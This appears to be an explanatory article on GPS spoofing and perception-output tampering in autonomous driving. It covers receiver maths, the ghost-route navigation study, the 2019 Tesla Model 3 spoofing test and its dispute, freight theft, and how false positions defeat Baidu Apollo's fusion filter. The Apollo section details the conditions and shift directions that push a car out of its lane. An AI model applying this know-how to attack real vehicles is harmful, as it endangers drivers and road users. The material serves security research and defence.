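# GPS spoofing and attacks on perception outputs in autonomous driving systems

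## How driving systems use satellite positions and perception outputs

An autonomous driving system uses sensors and software to steer, accelerate and brake a vehicle. Much of what it does depends on the vehicle's position and the perception output, both of which it computes. It works out the position partly from the radio signals of navigation satellites. The perception output is the list of vehicles, pedestrians and lane lines that neural networks extract from camera images and laser scans. If either is wrong, the vehicle can steer or brake wrongly even when every camera image is genuine. The best-known way to corrupt the position is GPS spoofing, in which an attacker transmits false satellite signals that make a receiver compute a wrong position or time. A software fault, an intruder or a researcher running a test can corrupt either the position or the perception output.

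GPS, the Global Positioning System, is the American global navigation satellite system (GNSS). Others include Russia's GLONASS, China's BeiDou and the European Union's Galileo, and much of the literature writes "GPS" for all of them. Security researchers were late to study positioning in self-driving cars. When *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) examined satellite spoofing of these cars, recent work in the field was mostly about perception, such as malicious stickers on traffic signs.

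### One moment of driving

A car is travelling at 14 metres per second (about 50 km/h) along a city street, with a slower truck ahead and a cyclist on the right. A modular driving system handles this situation through a chain of separate programs, each passing its result to the next. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks and countermeasures, finds much the same chain in cars, ground robots and drones.

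A driving system first collects data from its sensors. Cameras record images, a laser scanner (LiDAR) measures the distance to surrounding surfaces and returns a cloud of points, and radar measures distances and speeds. A satellite receiver estimates the vehicle's position, and an inertial measurement unit (IMU) measures its acceleration and rotation.

Localization estimates where the car is on its map. The estimate must be accurate to centimetres to keep the car in its lane, and no single sensor is that accurate everywhere, so most systems combine several, which is called multi-sensor fusion. In the design that Shen and colleagues describe, the system uses the IMU to update the estimate from moment to moment, and corrects it with the satellite position and a comparison of the current laser scan with a stored one. A Kalman filter usually combines these measurements, weighting each by its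 uncertainty. The output is the car's position, orientation and velocity. In Autoware, a widely available open-source system, planning, control and perception all use this output, according to its *Localization component design*.

Meanwhile, the perception system detects the truck and the cyclist in the current frame. Tracking matches them to objects in earlier frames, gives each a lasting identity and estimates its velocity. Prediction extends their motion over the next few seconds, often as several possible paths with a probability for each. The planner uses the route, the car's position and these objects to select a path and a speed, in this case slowing behind the truck. Control converts the path into steering, throttle and brake commands.

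In the highly automated systems that Shen and colleagues examined, perception only detects obstacles, and localization alone is used to detect when the car has left its lane. Even a perfect perception module will therefore not stop a car from driving over a kerb if the car's position estimate is wrong.

### What a perception output looks like

The thing that reaches the planner is surprisingly plain. ROS's *autoware_perception_msgs*, the message definitions that Autoware's programs use to exchange perception results, specify a header followed by a list of objects. For the street above, with invented numbers, the core of such a list might read:

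| Identity | Class | Nearest edge ahead (m) | Offset to the left (m) | Length × width × height (m) | Heading relative to the car | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | Truck | 22.0 | 0.1 | 7.5 × 2.4 × 3.1 | 0° | 9.0 |
| 23 | Bicycle | 12.5 | −2.4 | 1.8 × 0.6 × 1.7 | 2° | 4.5 |
| 31 | Car | 35.0 | 3.4 | 4.5 × 1.8 × 1.5 | 180° | 13.0 |

Each row is a box with a position, a size, a heading and a speed. Real messages carry more. For example, an older Autoware definition allows up to ten predicted paths per object, each with its own confidence value. According to Autoware's *Perception component design*, the planner also receives the state of the traffic lights, a map of blind spots, and the raw points of anything the car must not hit, whether or not a detector has identified it. These points are a partial backup if a box goes missing.

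An attacker can alter the driving by making small changes to the table, without changing any pixels in the camera image. The car is closing on the truck at 5 metres per second, so it would close the 22-metre gap in 4.4 seconds. If the attacker changes the distance to 32 metres, the planner calculates 6.4 seconds instead. If the attacker changes the truck's speed to 14 metres per second, the gap appears constant and there appears to be no reason to brake.

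Lane lines reach the planner in one of two ways. Autoware reads lane areas from its stored map, which makes them only as good as the car's position on that map. Systems that drive without a detailed map have a camera network report the lines instead, commonly as a curve such as

y(x) = a + bx + cx²

where y is the sideways position of the line at a distance x ahead, a is its offset from the car now, b its angle, and c half its curvature. Adding 0.0005 to c, the equivalent of a gentle bend with a radius of one kilometre, moves the line by 0.8 metres at a point 40 metres ahead.

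### End-to-end models

An end-to-end model replaces most of the chain with one neural network that maps sensor data and route information directly to a path or to controls. The roadmap in Autoware's *Autonomous driving stack architecture* shows that developers can make this change gradually. They can replace only the planner with a neural network and keep the list of boxes. The current release, Autoware 2.0.0, offers such a planner as an option, but its default is still the rule-based chain. Developers can also use learned models for both perception and planning but keep a defined interface between them, which makes testing easier. The most complete change is to a single network with no explicit lane or traffic-light detection. The project's repository includes one example, VAD, which turns six camera images into a trajectory.

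A single network of that sort represents the truck as a pattern spread over many internal values, so there is no row 17 to edit, and nobody can easily tell which values encode "22 metres". The network may still use the car's position, though. The roadmap describes one version in which the network receives the car's location on a detailed map, and another in which it gets only a sat-nav-style map. It also describes a hybrid, which companies are developing, where a separate safety module checks the network's path against conventional detections, so the system again includes a perception output.

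### How a receiver computes its position

A GPS receiver measures its distance from a satellite by timing the satellite's signal. NIST's *How Do You Measure Your Location Using GPS?*, an explainer from the US standards institute, lists 31 satellites, 27 of them in operation, at a height of about 20,200 kilometres. Each one continuously broadcasts the time and its own position. The receiver subtracts the time the signal was sent from the time it arrived and multiplies the difference by the speed of light. Even from a satellite directly overhead, the signal takes about 67 milliseconds to arrive.

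The clocks are the difficulty. Those on the satellites are accurate to three billionths of a second, in which light travels about 90 centimetres. A receiver has a cheap clock, and if that is off by one millionth of a second, every distance comes out wrong by 300 metres. But it is the same error for every satellite, since the receiver times all the signals with one clock, and so it can be solved for. For satellite number i the measured distance is

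ρᵢ = |sᵢ − x| + c·b

where sᵢ is the satellite's position, x the receiver's position, c the speed of light and b the receiver's clock error. There are four unknowns, three coordinates and b, which is why, as Scientific American explains, a receiver needs at least four satellites.

NIST puts ordinary GPS accuracy at 4.9 metres, more than the width of a typical lane. Receivers built for self-driving cars reach centimetre accuracy using corrections from ground stations, though atmospheric delays and reflections off buildings can still degrade it.

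### Spoofing, jamming and replay

That equation doesn't depend on where a signal came from, so the receiver will also solve for x using a false signal that has the right structure. The formats of civilian signals are public so that anyone can build a receiver. FAA's *GPS Interference*, a 2024 briefing summary from the US aviation regulator, adds that the signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, that they are neither encrypted nor authenticated, and that most devices accept whatever they receive. A stronger false signal can therefore displace the real one.

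NCCIC's *Improving the Operation and Development of Global Positioning System (GPS) Equipment* (2023), guidance from a US government cybersecurity centre, distinguishes two classes of spoofing. Measurement spoofing falsifies the signals' arrival times, and therefore ρᵢ in the equation. Data spoofing falsifies the signal's digital message, which includes information about the satellite's position, sᵢ. The effects may be delayed and can persist after the false signals stop.

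Galileo is the only large civilian satellite navigation system that now signs its data. Since July 2025 it has broadcast a digital signature that lets a suitable receiver verify that the navigation message is authentic. According to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026), this reduces the impact of spoofing but prevents neither spoofing nor jamming. Galileo does not yet authenticate the ranging signal itself, which is the part that measurement spoofing imitates, or GPS navigation data, but both are planned.

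Jamming drowns out the satellite signals with noise, so the receiver reports a poor position or none. The Aviation Cyber Initiative's *Best Practices for Airport GPS Disruption Resiliency* also uses the word for interference from natural causes such as solar flares. A driving system's software can easily detect a missing position and fall back on other sensors, but a spoofed position arrives on time and may look entirely normal.

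Replaying genuine signals, or meaconing, falls between the two. A device picks up real satellite signals, amplifies them and sends them out again slightly late. In the simplest arrangement, all the signals are late by the same extra amount. In the equation, a delay common to every satellite goes into the clock error b and leaves the position unchanged. The receiver therefore reports the place where the device's own antenna picked up the signals (Psiaki and Humphreys, *GNSS Spoofing and Detection*), along with a time that is slightly behind. A person replaying signals does not have to imitate authentic ones, but has less freedom to tailor them to a purpose, as *GNSS spoofing*, a report for the Dutch radio regulator, notes (van Es, van Bruggen-van Putten and Zelle, 2019).

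Replay can take over a receiver only partially. *Characterization of the Multipath Situation Under Meaconing* (2026) examines the case where the genuine and repeated signals arrive so close together that the receiver tracks a blend of both. In its simulations, this blend caused errors of up to 15 metres in the measured distance to a satellite. According to the paper, such blending is more likely for pedestrians and vehicles than for aircraft, because the repeater can be closer to them.

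It is hard to say how often any of this happens to cars. Van Es and colleagues judged in 2019 that spoofing was rare outside the laboratory, and they knew of no authenticated criminal case. Signal repeaters in airport hangars accidentally caused some of the recorded incidents. The situation in aviation has changed a good deal since then. According to slides from the FAA briefing, aircraft lost GPS about 150,000 times in some five million flights between June 2022 and June 2023. These figures don't give a rate for cars, because they cover aircraft and count losses of signal, which mostly relate to jamming.

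### Three uses of a satellite position

How much harm a false position can do depends on what the car uses it for.

The most familiar use of satellite positions is choosing the route. An error of a few metres rarely matters for this, since the software only needs to identify the road the car is on and the distance to the next junction. A larger error can make the car take a wrong turn or exit too early. Even then, the car may still keep to its lane and avoid other vehicles if those tasks rely on other sensors.

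Placing the car in its lane requires far more accuracy. A sideways error of one metre can put a wheel over the line, and the planner will keep following a path that is correct on the map even though the car is in the wrong place on the road.

The last use of satellite positions is to correct other sensors. An IMU measures acceleration, which software adds up over time to get a position, so small errors grow. A constant error of 0.05 metres per second squared becomes 2.5 metres after ten seconds. Satellite positions correct this drift. In a fused system, the satellite position influences lane placement through this same correction, so the two uses overlap. A typical spinning LiDAR takes about a tenth of a second to complete a sweep, during which a car at 14 metres per second moves 1.4 metres. Software also uses the car's estimated motion to correct the resulting distortion, so a false position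 or velocity can corrupt LiDAR data that nobody has tampered with.

Not every system uses satellite positions in all three ways. In the default set-up of Autoware's *Localization*, the car estimates its position by matching laser scans to a map and combining the result with motion-sensor data. Autoware can use the satellite position as a first guess when it starts up. Spoofing such a car after it has started driving would presumably have much less effect than spoofing one whose filter uses satellite positions continuously.

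### Where to perturb the system

A perturbation is a controlled change to a value inside or entering the driving system, made to see how the system's behaviour changes. A tester can perturb the sensor data, for instance by adding fog to a camera image or deleting laser points, and ready-made libraries exist for this. They can also shift the position data or edit the perception outputs listed in the table above.

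For both positions and detected objects, the exact point where an attack enters the system matters. Shifting the satellite position before fusion tests whether the filter resists the attack, while shifting the fused position assumes the filter has failed and tests only the planner and the controller. Autoware has a component that keeps an object alive for a short time when a detector misses it, so deleting a truck from one frame of detections may have no effect. Deleting it from the list that the planner reads takes effect immediately.

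Zhang and colleagues focus their survey on how an attack on one component affects the whole driving system. They draw each attack as a graph that runs from the physical interference through errors inside the system to consequences on the road, with conditions attached to every step. They stress that a successful attack on one component does not guarantee harm to the whole. In one case, an attacker creates a phantom vehicle by interfering with a LiDAR. The phantom has to appear very near the car to cause hard braking directly, and placing one within five metres is difficult against modern sensors. A phantom at medium range that moves from frame to frame can have a greater effect. The tracker accepts it, the predictor extends its path into the car's own, and the planner brakes to avoid the predicted collision. A tester who perturbed the laser data and checked only the detector would miss this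 effect. The survey leaves out end-to-end models, for which the intermediate steps of such a graph are much harder to draw.

### Recorded tests, live tests and real attacks

An open-loop test, also called an offline test, runs the system on a fixed recording. The tester changes a value and notes what the planner would have done, but the planner's response doesn't affect the recorded drive. In a closed-loop test, which takes place in a simulator or on a track, the car's response changes what its sensors pick up next.

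Suppose a tester shifts every reported position half a metre to the left. In an open-loop test, the planner outputs a correction to the right, but the recorded drive doesn't change, so the same correction comes out in every frame. In a closed-loop test, the car moves right. It may settle half a metre to the right of the lane's centre, where the reported position is centred and the corrections stop. It may also scrape a parked car on the way, or the laser match may diverge from the satellite position and the filter may reject the false value. Open-loop tests are cheap, repeatable and good at showing which values a planner is sensitive to, but they can't show these outcomes, so they are a poor guide to whether the car recovers. Shen and colleagues ran their main experiments on recorded drives, then separately tested what happened when the driving controls responded. Their success rates changed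 by less than 4%.

Changing a value in software also differs from attacking through the physical world. A tester can set any value at any moment, for as long as the test requires. An attacker with a transmitter has to capture the receiver and then get past the fusion filter, without knowing much about either. Van Es and colleagues list uncertainty about how a given target will respond among the reasons spoofing is hard in the field. A software test can show how one particular car would respond if the false value got in, but it doesn't measure how likely that is.

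The distinction is not always clear, however. The Dutch report also counts attacks that involve no radio signal, where an intruder alters the position by computer. It acknowledges that calling this spoofing is debatable, but includes it because a successful attack has the same result.

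## False route guidance and the 2019 Tesla Model 3 demonstration

Sending a car down the wrong road is the simplest thing a spoofer can do, but it is harder than it sounds. If an attacker moves the reported position at random, the navigation software will soon give an impossible instruction, such as a left turn on a motorway where the driver can see no road to the left. In *All Your GPS Are Belong To Us*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2018) looked for false positions that avoid such instructions.

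### Turn instructions that fit the wrong streets

In their worked example, a visitor driving from New Jersey to the Empire State Building comes out of the Lincoln Tunnel into Manhattan, where the attacker shifts the phone's reported position to a nearby "ghost" location. The navigation app calculates a new route from the ghost location to the Empire State Building and reads out the turns. The driver makes those turns from the car's real position, and so follows a path of roughly the same shape through different streets.

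For this to work, the two paths have to match junction by junction. When the app announces a right turn, there must be a real right turn ahead. The lengths have to match too, because the false position must reach the end of its street just as the car reaches the end of the real one. If the real street has length Lᵥ and the ghost street has length L_g, the false position has to move L_g/Lᵥ times as fast as the car. Zeng and colleagues allowed only a small fractional difference ω, so that the driver wouldn't notice:

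(1 − ω)·Lᵥ ≤ L_g ≤ (1 + ω)·Lᵥ

If the real street is 300 metres long and the ghost street is 315, for instance, the false position moves 5% faster than the car. The search program worked outwards from the car's true position one junction at a time and dropped any path that broke either rule.

Zeng and colleagues searched city maps for matches to 600 recorded taxi trips in Manhattan and Boston. They found at least one usable wrong route for every trip, with an average of 335. For 599 of the trips, at least one matching route included a stretch against the traffic. The real danger is lower than this suggests, because the map search ignored no-entry signs and oncoming headlights, and the researchers never tested whether a driver would go that way.

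The researchers tested the radio attack on their own car, on suburban roads in China after midnight, with a permit from the local regulator. One author drove and followed Google Maps while another ran the attack from the back seat. The car finished 2.1 kilometres from its destination on one route and 2.5 on the other. The driver knew about the attack, so these trips show only that the false instructions can arrive in time for each turn.

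To find out whether drivers would notice false guidance, the researchers recruited 40 people, half in the United States and half in China, and told them they were testing driving software. The participants used a keyboard and mouse to steer through a modified truck-driving game set in Budapest, with a phone running Google Maps beside them. A server sent the phone false positions, so this part of the study involved no radio signals. Some press coverage, including a 2019 article in the insurance magazine Carrier Management, gave the mistaken impression that the participants drove a real car.

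Each participant made the same delivery up to four times, in different light and weather. The correct route used only local roads and the false one included a highway, so participants had a fair chance of spotting the mismatch. Thirty-eight of the 40 followed the false instructions to the wrong destination every time. The other two noticed that they were on a highway while the phone showed a local road, and one of them also saw a petrol station that wasn't on the map. Almost everybody noticed the phone losing its signal for about 30 seconds as the attack began, but they kept going, and most said later that they had seen GPS fail before.

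The rate on real roads is probably lower than 95%. One participant said that nobody in a game fears red lights or crashing, and Hungarian street names may have been hard for these drivers to check. All of them drove a single route. However, half had a computer science background, and Zeng and colleagues argue that the general public would be easier to fool. The attack also needs a driver who depends on directions. The American participants rated how often they used GPS navigation at an average of 7.85 out of 10 for unfamiliar places and 4.55 for familiar ones.

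### The Model 3 at the false exit

A person made the turn in all these tests. Zeng told Carrier Management that the threat to a Tesla depends on which manoeuvres the car can make based on its GPS position without the driver's participation or permission. Navigate on Autopilot, which Tesla introduced in October 2018 according to the security company Sophos, could guide the car along a highway route, change lanes and take exits under the driver's supervision. By mid-2019 drivers could turn off the requirement to confirm each lane change.

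Regulus Cyber, an Israeli company that sold protection against spoofing, tested this feature on a Model 3 in June 2019. Its staff fixed a small antenna to the roof so that the false signals wouldn't reach other vehicles, and an employee sat at the wheel. Inside Unmanned Systems carried the company's announcement in *Tesla Model S and Model 3 Prove Vulnerable to GPS Spoofing Attacks*. When the spoofing began, the car was travelling at a steady speed in the middle of its lane, nearly five kilometres before its planned exit. The false position put it about 150 metres before the exit, and the car braked abruptly, signalled right and turned off the main road.

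The car turned into an emergency lay-by. *Hackers Do the Dirty to Another Tesla Model 3* (The Truth About Cars, 2019) quotes a longer account from Regulus, in which the car was passing a dotted white line on its right that led into the lay-by when the GPS position changed. It slowed from about 97 km/h to 24 km/h and steered in. The driver had his hands on his lap, and by the time he took the wheel it was too late to get back onto the highway safely. According to the announcement, he took control "immediately", but in both accounts the car had left the highway before he could stop it.

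So the false exit was at least a real piece of road. Zeng and colleagues needed a search program to find places where a false instruction matched a real turn, whereas Regulus seems to have found one by luck. Most likely, the map showed an exit on the right, the cameras detected a dotted line and an opening there, and the software treated the opening as the exit, though only the car's logs could confirm this.

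*Running a Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot off the Road with GPS Spoofing* (2019) quotes other disturbances that Regulus reported in the Model 3, including extreme acceleration and deceleration, rapid lane-change suggestions, unnecessary signalling and several attempts to leave the highway at the wrong place. Under attack, the navigation system displayed wrong positions and could not plot an accurate route. In an earlier test on a Model S, the air suspension raised and lowered the car while it was moving, because the software set the ride height based on the road the car appeared to be on.

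Some of the more alarming effects are harder to attribute to a particular car. In *Research on GPS Resiliency & Spoofing Mitigation Techniques Across Applications*, Zangvil (2019), Regulus's technology chief, told a US government advisory board about cars accelerating to 100 km/h in a 30 km/h zone, slowing to 50 km/h on a 100 km/h road, and braking for intersections that weren't there. In *We spoofed a Tesla and really scared our co-worker!* (2019), the RNT Foundation, which campaigns for more robust satellite navigation, attributed all of these effects to a Tesla. But Zangvil's slides mention only "cars", and Regulus had also found vulnerable receivers from other manufacturers.

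Whichever cars were involved, the effects are what one would expect if the software looks up speed limits, junctions and suspension settings on a stored map. A false position on another road would make it retrieve the wrong values, so a car could stay centred in the correct lane while driving at three times the speed limit.

Regulus's announcement listed what went wrong but not what kept working, though some of that can be inferred from its description. The car steered along an actual turn-off without hitting anything, and the driver could still take over. That would fit Carrier Management's report that Teslas don't use GPS or maps to control the steering. Regulus also described "extreme driving instability", which, without a measurement of lateral deviation, could mean drifting out of the lane or just hard braking and repeated attempts to exit.

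### The dispute over the test

Tesla replied twice, and some coverage combined the replies. Loveday (2019), in *Tesla Model 3 Spoofed Off Highway With GPS System Hack*, gives them in order. After the Model S test, Tesla said that spoofing can affect any product that uses public GPS and that it was taking steps to introduce safeguards. It called the effect on its cars minimal, saying that spoofing would at most change the suspension height or misdirect someone driving manually. It added that Regulus hadn't tested Autopilot. Loveday suspects that this remark prompted Regulus to do so.

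The Model 3 made the wrong turn itself, which went beyond what Tesla said could happen "at most". Tesla dismissed the result as marketing by a company that wanted to sell a product, and said it had no safety concerns about the claims. Tesla had a point about the motive, since Zangvil's presentation moves from the test findings to Pyramid, Regulus's own spoofing-detection technology. The RNT Foundation, which publicized the tests favorably, disclosed that Regulus was a corporate member. But a commercial motive doesn't explain why the car turned into a lay-by, and Tesla didn't explain it in its statement.

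The technology site Ars Technica made a better case against Regulus. It judged the hack plausible but its implications "wildly overstated", and the RNT Foundation's *Spoofing a Tesla* (2019) reproduced this verdict. The article, reposted as Tech Deeps' *Claims of Tesla hack wide of the mark* (2019), doesn't make much of the antenna on the roof, although an IHS Markit analyst told Carrier Management that any reasonably alert motorist would notice it. Ars Technica's reporter replied, in effect, that a criminal wouldn't bother with one, because its purpose was to keep the signal weak and avoid affecting others nearby. Measurements by Zeng and colleagues support the reporter. They took over the GPS on a phone in a separate car from tens of metres away, although a phone differs from a car's built-in receiver.

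Ars Technica's main objection was that the Model 3 took the wrong road but never left the road. The reporter compared the attack to giving a driver the wrong map, which may get them lost but won't make them drive into a tree. The reporter argued that GPS only helps a car decide which road to take, while cameras, radar and ultrasonic sensors determine where the road is. Tesla, Uber and Cruise all told the reporter much the same.

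This fits the evidence on the Model 3 but goes too far as a claim about self-driving cars in general. The systems that Shen and colleagues attacked also use the satellite position to help place the car within its lane. The family-holiday comparison leaves out speed, too. Parents with the wrong map can still read the speed-limit signs, and braking from 97 to 24 km/h on a highway is dangerous if there is a lorry behind, even if the car stays on the road.

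Regulus had made a similar argument before the Ars Technica article appeared, in its answer to Tesla's first reply. Zangvil argued that unintended acceleration and braking are a safety problem in themselves, and that the effects grow stronger and less predictable as driver assistance uses GPS more. In Zangvil's view, if Tesla's defence was that drivers must override Autopilot during an attack, Autopilot could not be trusted to function safely during one. Regulus responded to its later critics in a webinar on 11 July, according to the RNT Foundation's *Tesla Spoofing Discussed, Explained* (2019). Two years later the company still maintained that Navigate on Autopilot used GPS for "several driving decisions", in an article excerpted in the RNT Foundation's *Two years since the Tesla GPS hack* (2021). That claim does not necessarily conflict with the Ars Technica article, since leaving a highway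 is a driving decision.

The test is decent evidence that GPS spoofing can affect route choice. A false position made a car using Navigate on Autopilot leave the highway at the wrong place before its supervising driver could prevent it. It is unclear how reliably this would happen again, because the company that ran the test had a stake in the result, and there was no public video of the Model 3 run when Loveday wrote at the end of June 2019.

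The test shows very little about lane keeping. Regulus moved the car's reported position several kilometres along its route. To test lane keeping, Regulus would have had to shift the position a metre or two sideways on a stretch with no exit and record whether the car followed.

### Stolen freight

In 2019, van Es and colleagues knew of no authenticated criminal case of spoofing, but there is now better evidence that criminals use it on the roads. On 26 October 2026 Ars Technica, drawing on an NBC News investigation, reported that thieves had taken more than $100 million worth of data-centre equipment in transit since June. According to the opening of the report, reproduced in the RNT Foundation's *Highway thieves are spoofing GPS to steal millions in data center-bound cargo* (2026), the thieves rely mostly on online fraud. They break into freight brokers' accounts, post fake shipments and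 send a malicious link to the trucking companies that respond, then use those companies' accounts to bid for real loads. The driver who collects the cargo sometimes does not know that anything is wrong. In one of the largest thefts, the thieves also spoofed the tracking coordinates so that nobody could monitor the load.

The thieves therefore deceived the cargo tracking, not a truck's navigation or driving system. It is uncertain whether they fooled a satellite receiver, because "spoofed coordinates" could mean either false radio signals near the tracker or a false position entered by computer, and the thieves already had access to the trucking companies' accounts.

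RF Design's *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Targets Trucking* quotes a 2026 cybersecurity report from the National Motor Freight Traffic Association, an American trucking body, which calls GPS spoofing a prevalent technique for hiding unauthorised route changes and misleading tracking systems during thefts. ORNL, a US government laboratory, says that international criminal networks have adopted spoofing to steal loaded long-haul trucks. Unlike a jammed tracker, a spoofed one can keep reporting a normal journey. In the thefts that Ars Technica described, a person drove the truck, and the false position was meant to deceive whoever was tracking the load on a screen.

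## Satellite spoofing against Baidu Apollo's fused localization

The Model 3 test did not show whether a false satellite position can push a car out of its lane. Shen and colleagues investigated this question. Their project page, *FusionRipper*, rules out Tesla's Autopilot as a target because Autopilot uses cameras to stay in its lane and does not compute a centimetre-level position on a map. Robotaxis often do compute such a position, so the researchers attacked the localization software of Apollo, Baidu's driving system, which was already carrying taxi passengers in China.

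### Why fusion looked like a defence

Wan, Yang and colleagues (2017) built this software at Baidu and describe it in *Robust and Precise Vehicle Localization based on Multi-sensor Fusion*. It combines satellite positions, laser scans matched to a map, and IMU readings. Satellite positions are most reliable in the open. Laser matching works best in streets with many distinctive surfaces, and worst in bad weather or where roadworks have changed the scene. The IMU drifts, but jamming and spoofing don't affect it because it needs no outside signal.

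The LiDAR locator matches laser scans to a map divided into small cells, each with a typical height and reflectivity. It compares the latest scan with the map at many slightly different positions and calculates how well each one fits. Uncertainty is low when one position clearly fits best and high when several fit about equally well. When uncertainty is high, the fusion filter gives more weight to the satellite position. In tests over more than 60 kilometres in real traffic, the system was accurate to between 5 and 10 centimetres.

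Baidu's engineers designed the filter to cope with sensors that fail, not with an attacker who controls one of its three sources. The other two sources may therefore not defeat a spoofing attack, although several security papers had suggested they would. A receiver with blocked signals usually reports high uncertainty along with its poor position, so the filter gives it little weight, but a spoofed receiver can report a wrong position with low uncertainty.

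The sources also depend slightly on one another. The LiDAR locator searches the map around the position given by the motion estimate, which the filter keeps correcting. If the fused position is far enough off, the locator will presumably search the wrong part of the map.

### The filter and its outlier test

Apollo's filter is a Kalman filter, as were 14 of the 18 fusion designs that Shen and colleagues found in papers from leading robotics conferences in 2018 and 2019. It alternates between two steps. In the prediction step, it moves the last estimate forward using data from the IMU:

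xₖ = Fₖ x̂ₖ₋₁

Pₖ = Fₖ P̂ₖ₋₁ Fₖᵀ + Q

Here k is the step number, x̂ₖ₋₁ is the previous estimate of the car's position, velocity and orientation, and xₖ is the prediction for the current step. The matrix Fₖ turns the previous estimate into the prediction using the acceleration and rotation measured by the IMU, and the superscript T marks a transpose. The covariance matrices P̂ₖ₋₁ and Pₖ describe the uncertainty of the previous estimate and of the prediction. Q is the fixed uncertainty that each prediction adds.

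In the update step, the filter corrects the prediction with a measured position zₖ, which comes from either the satellite receiver or the LiDAR locator:

Kₖ = Pₖ Hᵀ (H Pₖ Hᵀ + Rₖ)⁻¹

x̂ₖ = xₖ + Kₖ (zₖ − H xₖ)

P̂ₖ = Pₖ − Kₖ H Pₖ

The matrix H extracts the position from the full state, so zₖ − H xₖ is the gap between the measured and predicted positions. Rₖ is the uncertainty of the measurement. The Kalman gain, Kₖ, sets how much of the gap the filter adds to its estimate, and it is high when the prediction is uncertain and the measurement is precise. x̂ₖ and P̂ₖ are the new estimate and its uncertainty.

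Before each update, an outlier test checks whether the gap is plausible:

χ²ₖ = (zₖ − H xₖ)ᵀ Sₖ⁻¹ (zₖ − H xₖ), where Sₖ = H Pₖ Hᵀ + Rₖ

Sₖ is the combined uncertainty of the prediction and the measurement, so the chi-squared value χ²ₖ is the squared gap between them relative to its expected size. The usual limit is 3.841, which the value for a genuine measurement of a single quantity exceeds about one time in twenty. If χ²ₖ exceeds the limit, the filter discards the measurement or applies only part of it.

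For the car's sideways position alone, every matrix becomes a single number. H is 1, the gain is P/(P + R), and the chi-squared value is the squared gap divided by P + R. Suppose a spoofed receiver reports a position half a metre to the right of the filter's prediction, with a variance R of 0.09 square metres (a standard deviation of 30 centimetres). The table shows the results at two levels of filter uncertainty.

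| | Low filter uncertainty | High filter uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Filter variance P (m²) | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Kalman gain | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Shift in the estimate | 5 cm | 25 cm |
| Chi-squared value (limit 3.841) | 2.5 | 1.4 |

The false position passes the test in both cases. When the filter's uncertainty is high, the same false position moves the estimate five times as far. It also looks less suspicious, because a larger gap is then normal.

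The LiDAR locator, which in Apollo supplies five positions for every satellite position, then pulls the estimate back. If those five are correct and have a variance of 0.01, they shrink the 5-centimetre error to about 0.9 centimetres (ignoring the small uncertainty that the IMU steps add in between). In the high-uncertainty case, if the LiDAR match is poor, with a variance of 0.5, five correct LiDAR positions reduce the 25-centimetre error only to about 17 centimetres, and the next false satellite position adds to that error.

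After several rounds of this, the test can start to reject the correct measurement. Suppose the estimate is now 0.8 metres to the right of the car's true position, the filter's variance is 0.04, and the LiDAR match has improved, returning its variance to 0.01. The LiDAR position is right, but its chi-squared value is 0.64/0.05 = 12.8, so the filter rejects it. A false satellite position another 0.5 metres to the right of the estimate has a value of only 0.25/0.13 = 1.9 and passes. This happens because the test compares each measurement only with the filter's own estimate, which is now closer to the false position than to the true one. Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect.

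### How far a false position can push the estimate

To find out how often this happens in Apollo, Shen and colleagues searched for the most damaging false positions. Baidu had released the filter only as a compiled program, so the researchers could not calculate these positions from its equations. Instead, at each satellite update in a ten-second window, they tried a range of false positions and kept the one that moved the fused position furthest. They call the result an upper bound, but choosing the best position at each update doesn't rule out a different sequence that would move the fused position further.

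They ran this search on two sets of data. One was synthetic, for a car driving along a straight road at a constant 72 km/h with no sensor noise. There, the fused position never moved more than 7.6 centimetres. The outlier test limited the shift from the first false position to about 6 centimetres, and the LiDAR positions removed most of that shift before the next false position arrived.

The other was a real recording of about four minutes that Baidu's team had made in Sunnyvale, California. Fusion usually worked here too. In 76% of the windows, the fused position moved less than 0.895 metres, the distance at which the researchers calculated that a car in the middle of its lane leaves a typical local road. But in 14% it moved more than 2 metres. In every one of these windows, the deviation grew exponentially, much as it did when the researchers removed the LiDAR positions from the filter.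 According to the logs, this happened because the filter was rejecting the LiDAR positions as outliers in the later part of these windows.

The 14% figure may come from a few vulnerable stretches of a single drive, since a four-minute recording contains only about 25 ten-second windows that don't overlap. It doesn't show that a car is vulnerable 14% of the time.

### What makes a take-over possible

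Shen and colleagues then worked through the equations for two false satellite positions with one IMU step and one LiDAR position between them. In one dimension, if the LiDAR position agrees with what the filter would have estimated without the attack, and the IMU step leaves the error unchanged, their result simplifies to

d₂ = (1 − K₂)(1 − K_L) K₁δ₁ + K₂δ₂

where d₂ is the deviation after the second false position, δ₁ and δ₂ are the distances of the false positions from the car's true position, K₁ and K₂ are the gains that the filter applies to them, and K_L is the gain that it applies to the LiDAR position. If K_L is close to 1, the LiDAR position wipes out almost everything the first false position achieved. If K_L is close to 0, most of it survives and the next false position adds to it.

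In the full version, the outcome depends, besides the false positions, on the filter's initial uncertainty, the uncertainty of the LiDAR position, the distance between the LiDAR position and the fused one, and the IMU's measurements. As that distance grows, the LiDAR position at first counteracts the attack more strongly, but beyond a certain point the filter treats it as an outlier and it no longer does so.

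The researchers checked which of the four factors were associated with take-overs in the Sunnyvale recording. The odds of a take-over were about 21 times higher in windows that started with high filter uncertainty, and about 12 times higher in windows with high LiDAR uncertainty. The distance between the LiDAR and fused positions mattered less, and the IMU's measurements had no statistically significant effect. Noisy sensors and imprecise map matching cause high uncertainty in ordinary driving, which would explain why the noise-free data contained no take-overs. The windows overlapped and came from one drive, so they are fairly weak evidence for ruling out the IMU, and the 2025 study described below disputes that result.

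### Why the car moves the opposite way

Apollo's steering controller, which runs 100 times a second, steers to keep the fused position at the lane's centre. If spoofing shifts that position to one side, the real car ends up the same distance off-centre on the other side. To force a car over the right-hand kerb, an attacker therefore has to shift the fused position to the left.

This is also why the researchers could judge success from the fused position alone. On a local road, a deviation of 0.895 metres takes the car off the road, and 2.405 metres puts it completely into the neighbouring lane. They counted the latter as driving the wrong way if the car had moved left into oncoming traffic. Highways have wider lanes and shoulders, so the distances there are 1.945 and 2.855 metres.

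### The two-stage attack

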